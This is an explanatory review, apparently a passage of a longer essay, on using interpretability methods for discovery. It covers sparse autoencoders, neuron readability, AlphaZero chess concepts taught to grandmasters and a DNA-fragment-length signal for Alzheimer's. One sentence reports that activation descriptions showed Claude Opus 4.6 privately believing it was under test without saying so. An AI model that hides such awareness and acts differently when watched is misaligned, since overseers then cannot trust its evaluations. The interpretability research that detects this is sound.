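amplify: **h** + α**d**

where α is the size of the increase. If removing fragment length lowers the disease score by about 3.0, the attribution was right. If the score hardly moves, other parts of the network may be making up for the loss.

Language models have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A feature can therefore take part in a computation even if removing it alone has no effect. A very large α has the opposite problem, since it can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and we then learn little from its response about how it normally works.

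The interpretability company Goodfire combined these methods in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. It trained a sparse autoencoder on an open language model with 8 billion parameters, labelled the features automatically, used gradients to find features that affected the output, and then changed those features to alter what the model wrote. The gradient calculation takes little compute, so it can narrow down the candidate features before interventions test them. A successful intervention shows that the model's score depends on fragment length, but not that fragment length is related to the disease.

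### What a feature looks like

An intervention can show that a feature matters and still leave people with no idea what it is. To see the feature, researchers can generate inputs that contain more or less of it. They start from a real input x and search for a new input x′ that makes

f(x′) − λ × distance(x, x′)

as large as possible, where f is the activation of the feature. The result is a counterfactual input, in which the feature has risen a lot although the input has changed little. With images, a search over individual pixels tends to produce specks that mean nothing to a person. Researchers can instead use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and move those numbers step by step in the direction that strengthens the feature. A specialist can then compare an eye scan with a version that has more of the feature and describe the difference.

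Features that occur together in the training data tend to change together in the generated images, so a specialist looking at the images may well name the wrong one. Carter and Nielsen noticed the same problem with smiling faces.

For language models, the counterfactual input can be text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave AI systems short descriptions of neurons and had them write text to activate those neurons. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the neurons respond to, though a description can pass this test and still miss other inputs that activate the neuron.

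### From a feature to a hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. To label one, a person looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and tries to say what they have in common. Doing this for thousands of features takes too long, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They show the model some inputs that activate the feature and some that don't, and ask for a short description of the difference.

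In the blood example, the description might be "many short fragments". The corresponding hypothesis about the world is that people with the disease have more short DNA fragments in their blood. Researchers can test this without the network by measuring the fragments. If the relationship is numerical, they can also use symbolic regression to express it as a formula instead of a phrase.

Rajiv Movva and colleagues built a general method of this kind, HypotheSAEs (2025), for texts that come with an outcome, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them. The method works as follows:

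1. An existing language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the embeddings down into features.
2. A statistical procedure selects the features that best predict clicks.
3. A language model compares headlines with and without each selected feature and describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

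Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts clicks. The researchers can test it by marking which headlines in a set they had put aside fit the description, then checking whether the marks predict clicks. If the description is wrong, the marks should fail to predict clicks even if the original feature predicted them well. On real data sets, Movva and colleagues' method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with.

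HypotheSAEs uses clicks as labels to show which headlines did well, but nobody has to suggest surprise as a reason. A scientist could use the same approach with patients' diagnoses in place of clicks. Describing the patterns would be the hard part, because a language model can put a pattern in headlines into words much more easily than a pattern in DNA.

Tigges and colleagues tested automated descriptions of neurons by giving a language model a description and asking whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. For one neuron that responds to Colorado, a vague description such as "places in America" would probably do almost as well. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to predict the neuron's activation at every token. They then switched the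 neuron off and substituted the predicted activations, which undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The 73% figure is for strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that describes activations in ordinary text instead of using a list of features. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

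The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Their technique starts from copies of the model under study, so that model must be able to write, and the technique would not work directly on a model of proteins or eye scans.

### How readable networks are

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who used to study individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argues that this judgment was mistaken. He reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7%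 or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The figures from 2023 were much lower. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 90%.

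Cammarata thinks most seemingly unrelated triggers are related. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In other cases, the labelling tool made triggers seem unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic was often active because "boat" was about to come next, but the tool had looked only at the preceding text. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news service that summarised a report in MIT Technology Review.

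Cammarata's results for image classifiers are also relevant to Olah's curve. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, without a larger model or different training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. If Cammarata is right, a small network can have simple, clear concepts, and at least some of the confusion that Olah attributed to a lack of capacity came from the architecture.

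The 90% figure depends a good deal on judgements about how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting, and whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he gave a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in November. Their model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected subnetworks, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

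Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name John in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Bible, because the name belongs to the program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so people may be able to read the fact even though it is spread over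 many neurons.

Sparsity may be less helpful in larger models than Tigges and colleagues' figure suggests. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone explaining one prediction of a larger model therefore has more neurons to read, even if each one is perfectly clear.

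The part of the network people read also matters. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably share space in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata can be right about neurons, and researchers may still need sparse autoencoders for the residual stream. That would affect many scientific uses, because probes and embeddings often draw on the residual stream rather than individual neurons.

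Other critics doubt that readable neurons would change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be about right. A description of a neuron covers when it is active and perhaps what it adds, but a model's behaviour depends on how a great many neurons work together, and nobody has explained that for a large model.

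Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how models work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

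Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are only indirect evidence about what is possible. Lindsey also gives urgent practical reasons, including that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it.

### What partial readability is good for

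Scientists may not need a complete account of a network to make discoveries with it, as long as they can check what they find. To form the hypothesis about short DNA fragments, they only need to read one feature correctly and show that the disease score depends on it. They can then test the hypothesis on blood samples without understanding the rest of the network.

These methods can't establish that a network has failed to learn something. If researchers search a model trained on eye scans and find no feature for a disease, the feature may be in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, or spread across neurons whose descriptions don't mention it. The researchers therefore shouldn't conclude that the scans contain no sign of the disease.

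The readable part is also unlikely to be representative of everything the network has learned. People and language models label features with concepts they already have, so familiar features get good labels and unfamiliar ones may go unexplained. For microscope AI, those unexplained features could be the most valuable. Cammarata's 90% figure comes from a language model, and people already have names for most of what there is to learn about language. The percentage could be different for a network trained on DNA and would need to be measured.

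Supervised methods still have an advantage when people already know what they are looking for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A doctor who wants to detect a known disease in medical scans would therefore probably do better to collect labels and train a classifier or a probe. Unsupervised methods are more useful when the doctor suspects that the scans contain something nobody has described.

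Hubinger's stricter version of microscope AI requires checking the whole network for optimization, which takes much more than reading one feature correctly. Even if people understood 97% of the neurons, the search they wanted to rule out could be in the other 3%, or in how individually understandable neurons work together.

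## Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that probes for known concepts cannot reveal. They extracted concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero without specifying them in advance, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.

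### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for everything people know about chess and M for everything the machine has learned about it. The two overlap, and most interpretability research studies the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted to find M − H, the part of M that lies outside H. Their standard example comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with move 37 in the second game of their match. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

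Schut and colleagues count ideas that people lack as knowledge, along with new ways of reasoning with ideas that people already have. A machine can also beat people just by calculating more, but they don't count that as knowledge.

Chess suits this kind of search because centuries of play give a fairly good picture of H and anyone can measure whether a player has improved. AlphaZero is a particularly good subject because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

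McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already mapped part of the overlap between human chess knowledge and AlphaZero's. They trained linear probes to detect known concepts in AlphaZero's layers, including 116 that they programmed themselves and others from the conventional chess engine Stockfish. Many of the concepts became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's evaluations implied relative piece values close to those beginners learn.

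Most of the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it. Schut and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, looked for an answer in those later layers.

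The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. By useful, they mean that it can be taught to another person or AI system, who can then use it to solve a task. For example, someone who has learned the concept of a beak can find the beak on a bird they have never seen before. The researchers represent each concept as a vector, or direction, in the representation at one layer of the network. They acknowledge that this could miss concepts the network encodes in some other way.

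### Finding a concept without a label

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero picks its move from the results. The search also leaves behind a record of the lines of play that it considered and rated as worse. Schut and colleagues used this record in place of human labels:

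1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means that the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. An idea that separates them is one that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they took the line that the search chose and another line that it rated as clearly worse.
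3. They recorded a layer's activations after each move of both lines.
4. They computed the sparsest vector **v** (roughly, the one with the fewest nonzero entries) for which, at every step t,

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the position's score for the concept.

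Imagine a layer with only three neurons. After one move, the chosen line's activations exceed the worse line's by (1, 2, −1), and after two moves by (−1, 2, 3). The vector (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score both times. The first neuron alone would fail after the second move, and the third neuron alone would fail after the first. So whatever the second neuron encodes is a candidate for the reason AlphaZero preferred this line. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality as written, so the computation needs some extra condition to exclude it.)

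Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with worse lines that branch off one or more moves later, which rules out more of the vectors that fit by accident.

Many accidental vectors are still likely to remain, because layer 19, one of the two layers the team searched, has 16,384 neurons, and a single position supplies only a modest number of inequalities. A vector may therefore fit one position but have no meaning in others. To test for this, the team looked for other positions, which they call the concept's prototypes, where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one.

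### Keeping what is learnable and new

The team tested whether each concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of the concept's prototypes, so that the student could play chess but had not learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Selecting students and testing them this way removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

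Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's test positions than students trained on its prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may be better chess lessons in general. The experiment therefore does not show that each set teaches a separate idea.

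The evidence that the concepts are new to people is weaker. Schut and colleagues first asked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. For example, the rank would be 2 if every position's activations were a weighted sum of the same two patterns. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. At layer 23, the other layer they searched, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544.

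The gap at layer 19 is only about 5%, and any independent pattern adds to the rank, whether or not it is useful in chess. AlphaZero's games are also longer than human games and may contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that more varied inputs cannot explain the difference, because the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than those from human games (728 against 730). This answers only part of the objection, because rank is a limited measure of variety. Two sets of positions can have the same rank but combine their pieces very differently, and a network's later layers respond to combinations.

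They then gave each concept a novelty score. For each set of games, they found a series of basic directions from which one can rebuild the activations. They approximated the concept's vector as closely as possible with k directions from the human games, did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions)

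They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates after both filters.

A concept can pass this filter by a tiny margin. The filter also favours the concept, because the team extracted it from AlphaZero's games. Most importantly, the human directions describe how AlphaZero's network represents positions from human games, which is only a proxy for what grandmasters know. A grandmaster can know an idea that seldom comes up in play. A positive score therefore means that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's chess than of human chess, but players might still recognise it.

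### The grandmaster study

All four grandmasters were current or former holders of world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

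In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. The paper reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which seems to count the first set twice.

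| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on the right-hand side of the board (White's kingside). Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row (Qc1) and then regroups the pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept behind it as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

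In a puzzle for another concept, the grandmaster chose Be3, a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This leads to the same position, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but with the pawn still on h7, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third.

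The players liked AlphaZero's ideas. Their comments included "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one player called a position "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do".

### What the players may have learned

The study's best feature is that players had to find moves in new positions without a computer. This is close to the test of understanding that Krenn and colleagues borrowed from philosophy, and it is much harder than finding an explanation convincing. But players could score better on such puzzles for several reasons other than having learned a concept.

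Luck is one possible explanation for the players' improvement. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, chance would produce at least eight gains in ten changes about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because applying the usual formula to the published counts gives at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The formula also assumes that the results for each concept are independent, but each player supplied results for three or four concepts.

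The Lichess post suggests that the players already knew the ideas. Its author argues that people often spot a concept in a position but reject the move because they miss something later in the line, and that grandmasters calculate less well than AlphaZero. The bishop puzzle fits this account, since provoking a weakness is a familiar idea and the solution depends on seeing the queen sacrifice several moves later. This could explain the low scores in the first phase, but it does not explain the later rise in scores, because studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better.

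A more serious possibility is that the players learned something general about the puzzles. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a player might conclude that the natural move is usually wrong. Player 1, who accounts for five of the eleven extra correct answers, may have done something like this. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have become primed to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, but reply that top players routinely look for such moves anyway and so are arguably harder to prime. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, since they had a control only for the student networks. They could, for example, have shown each player the solutions for only some of the concepts and then tested the player on all of them. If scores had risen equally on the untaught concepts, that would have suggested a general practice effect.

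Choosing AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect sign of understanding. A player can find the right move for a different reason, or understand the plan but play its moves in another order. The team asked the players to write down their thinking, which could help distinguish these cases, but the main results are based only on the moves chosen.

For microscope AI, the most important missing comparison is with another group of grandmasters who study equally surprising AlphaZero moves chosen without the vectors. This would show what the vectors, which came from AlphaZero's internals, added. The grandmasters studied only AlphaZero's output, its moves and the lines from its search, and the vectors only determined which positions they saw. People can learn a good deal from outputs without this selection. *AI Finds A Way (2026)*, which collects anecdotes about AI systems, cites a 2023 study by Shin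 and colleagues in which human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared.

Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept. They kept it small because very few people play at this level and each puzzle takes a long time, and they gave each player different concepts to cover more of them. That choice makes sense when nobody knows which concepts people can learn, but it means they taught no concept to more than one player.

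### New concepts or new mixtures

AlphaZero's plans mostly combine ideas that players have long known, such as provoking weaknesses, sacrificing a queen and moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. Schut and colleagues say that each idea behind the bishop puzzle is known, and that what is new is how AlphaZero combines them and where it applies them. They suspect that people learn strong habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

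The researchers count a concept as new if it combines ideas in a new way. They also argue that describing any concept in words makes it sound old, because the words already stand for old ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. That may be right, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. They admit that it is not obvious what the bishop puzzle and the other published example of the same concept have in common. To look for a connection, they graphed how their concepts relate to known ones. The graph linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both standard ideas.

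The study gives decent evidence that AlphaZero uses familiar ideas in ways that surprise the best human players, and some evidence that those players can learn these uses from examples. It gives much weaker evidence that AlphaZero has a concept that was absent from human chess. Nobody has yet described one of the extracted concepts in words that another player could learn from.

### Attempts to go further

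Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster study. The team published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied a related method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of good and bad lines, reserving some features for what the lines share and others for how they differ. The features for differences should make it easy to tell good lines from bad ones, but a simple classifier using them scored only 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the shared features and about 0.5 for guessing. Poupart interpreted a few hand-picked features as familiar ideas, such as protecting pieces and threats by a rook, but no chess players tried to learn them.

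The concepts would be more convincing if they turned up in several training runs, since a concept from a single run could be peculiar to that program. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and found that the runs differed on a well-known position in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different move. Human experts consider the two moves equally good. It would also help to test the concepts beyond standard chess, since, as Lomasov and colleagues point out, Schut and colleagues analysed only standard positions.

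Press and Golubev extended the search for concepts to Go, draughts and shogi, but without looking inside any game-playing program. They have a language model propose a pattern as a short piece of code, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". They keep the pattern if it is more common in positions an engine rates as winning than in those it rates as losing, then use the collected patterns to explain particular moves. In chess, the most common patterns were textbook ideas such as extra material and having both bishops. Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between these explanations and ones the same language models wrote directly. They preferred the pattern-based explanations 60% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%.

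Press and Golubev's test for bad explanations could improve the grandmaster study. An explanation such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may fit every example and still have nothing to do with why the move is good. To catch such cases, they follow the good line for a while and then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move that gives up the advantage. The new position looks much like the others, but a sound explanation should no longer apply. Grandmasters could be tested on similar pairs of positions, where AlphaZero's idea works in one and fails in the other. This would expose players who had only learned to distrust natural moves, because they would choose the strange move in both.

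## DNA and protein models: a possible blood signal for Alzheimer's disease and other findings

In January 2026, Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which describes a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The researchers found that the model relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments, and they built a much simpler test from that observation. Unlike a chess idea, which a program can check within seconds by playing it out, a pattern found inside a model of human DNA has to be checked in patients or in a laboratory, which can take years.

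Dying cells release pieces of their DNA into the blood, called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) wrap around each spool, and a short linker connects it to the next. Enzymes cut the linkers more easily than the DNA on the spools, so the most common fragment is about 167 base pairs long, one spool's worth plus some linker. The fragments also carry methylation tags, whose pattern varies by cell type. Blood could therefore contain traces of what is happening in the brain, which doctors can rarely sample directly.

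### What the model relied on

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is a DNA letter or a mark for methylation. Pleiades first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then to reconstruct sequences.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a separate classifier on Pleiades's representations of DNA from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and the two groups were well matched in age and sex. Their blood yielded over 30 billion DNA fragments, and the researchers kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. The classifier merges the fragments from each region into one representation, merges the regions into one representation of the person, and converts that into a score.

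Goodfire studied the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the classifier. Probes could accurately recover a fragment's length and methylation from this layer, but they recovered less about where in the genome the fragment came from. To find out which of these properties the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and applied gradient attribution. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

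Location could still matter to the classifier, even though the representation of a single fragment contains little about where it came from. The classifier handles each region separately before combining them, so it can respond to short fragments in a particular region. A feature that correlates with length may also follow something else that varies with length. Methylation is an obvious candidate. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones.

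Goodfire also looked at how Pleiades represents fragments of different lengths. When the researchers reduced the representations to three dimensions, the fragments lay in order of length along a smooth U-shaped curve. Some of the points where the curve bends most or least are at lengths that biologists already knew to be important, including 147 and 167 base pairs. (The post describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another.) This is evidence that Pleiades had learned about nucleosomes, but it does not show that Alzheimer's affects them.

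### A simple model to test the idea

If fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's, a simple model should be able to use it without Pleiades. Goodfire chose seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, and computed each one in 354 regions associated with four cell types. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measures.

With only 81 people, many of these measures would distinguish patients from healthy people by chance. Goodfire therefore resampled the training group 100 times, selected the most useful measures each time, and kept the eleven that were selected in at least 90 rounds. These eleven came from all four cell types, and measures of very short fragments were overrepresented among them. Goodfire combined them in a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a simple probe. This is a proxy model, a model that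 is simple enough to read and built to test a finding from a more complicated one.

When preparing the data, Goodfire replaced each measure with its rank among all the regions in the same person, to reduce differences between batches of samples. If every fragment in someone's blood were ten base pairs shorter, the average length would fall by ten in every region, but the ranks would not change. The proxy model therefore responds to which regions have unusually short fragments compared with the rest of that person's DNA, so the result does not show whether people with Alzheimer's have shorter DNA fragments overall.

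Goodfire then tested the proxy model on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). These people differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and laboratories may also have collected and sequenced their samples differently.

The results are given as AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take every possible pair of one patient and one healthy person, and count how often the patient gets the higher score:

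AUROC = (pairs in which the patient scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ (all pairs)

For example, suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient with each healthy person gives nine pairs, and the patient scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect test gives 1.

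Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to measures of methylation and cell type so it could compare them with fragment length. The cell-type measures estimate how much of the DNA in each region came from a particular kind of cell.

| Measures used | Tested on | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | OPTIMA | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | OPTIMA | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
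| Cell type | OPTIMA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | OPTIMA | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier | Parkinson's disease data | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, which is some evidence of a real signal in the second cohort, but it ranges from barely better than guessing to excellent. By a standard approximation, a study would need about 160 patients and 160 healthy people to estimate an AUROC of 0.78 to within ±0.05.

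The evidence that fragment length is more useful than methylation is weaker still. Their intervals overlap a good deal, and the data are compatible with methylation being nearly as useful. The overlap doesn't settle the question, because both models scored the same 25 people and the right test would measure the difference between them directly. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 when Goodfire combined the measures is much too small to interpret with so few people.

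A high AUROC would also not be enough to make a useful medical test, because AUROC ignores how common the disease is, as Liu and colleagues point out in their review. If a test catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy people, and one person in ten has the disease, then only about 31% of the people it flags are ill.

### How new the signal is

Goodfire presents DNA fragment length as a new class of marker for Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers had used it for years, and Goodfire cites that work as one reason for its choice of measures. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, a 2020 conference abstract had also reported that Alzheimer's patients had similar total amounts of DNA to healthy older people but significantly less at two of the typical fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire's more careful claim, that nobody had systematically explored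 fragment patterns in Alzheimer's, may still be right.

Several of the researchers behind the 2020 abstract later measured fragment length in a larger group. Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, studied 35 patients and 35 healthy people. The median length was 167 base pairs in the patients and 165 in the healthy people, a difference well within chance (p = 0.451). This is evidence against any large overall shortening of fragments in Alzheimer's, but it does not contradict Goodfire's proxy model, which ignores overall shifts and compares regions within each person. Macías and colleagues also found no single methylation site that differed between the groups after correcting for the number of sites tested, although one short region did. This fits the weak results for methylation in OPTIMA.

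Fragment length may also be informative about other diseases of the nervous system. In two independent cohorts, Heuer (2024) found shorter fragments in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, than in healthy people. Goodfire tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's to see whether it detects neurodegeneration in general, and the score of 0.51 suggests that it doesn't. But differences in how samples were collected and processed can also make a classifier fail on new data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to include Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients in the same study and handle their blood samples the same way.

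This signal is highly sensitive to how the blood is handled. Liu and colleagues list the type of collection tube, the delay before processing, storage temperature and repeated freezing among the things that can change the measured lengths. If a tube of blood stands too long, white blood cells break down and add their own DNA. Ranking the regions removes an effect that shifts every region equally, but extra DNA from white blood cells would probably affect some regions more than others. One experiment in the review also found that the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of eating and fell again by two hours. If patients and healthy volunteers gave blood at different times of day, a model could learn to separate them by how recently they had eaten.

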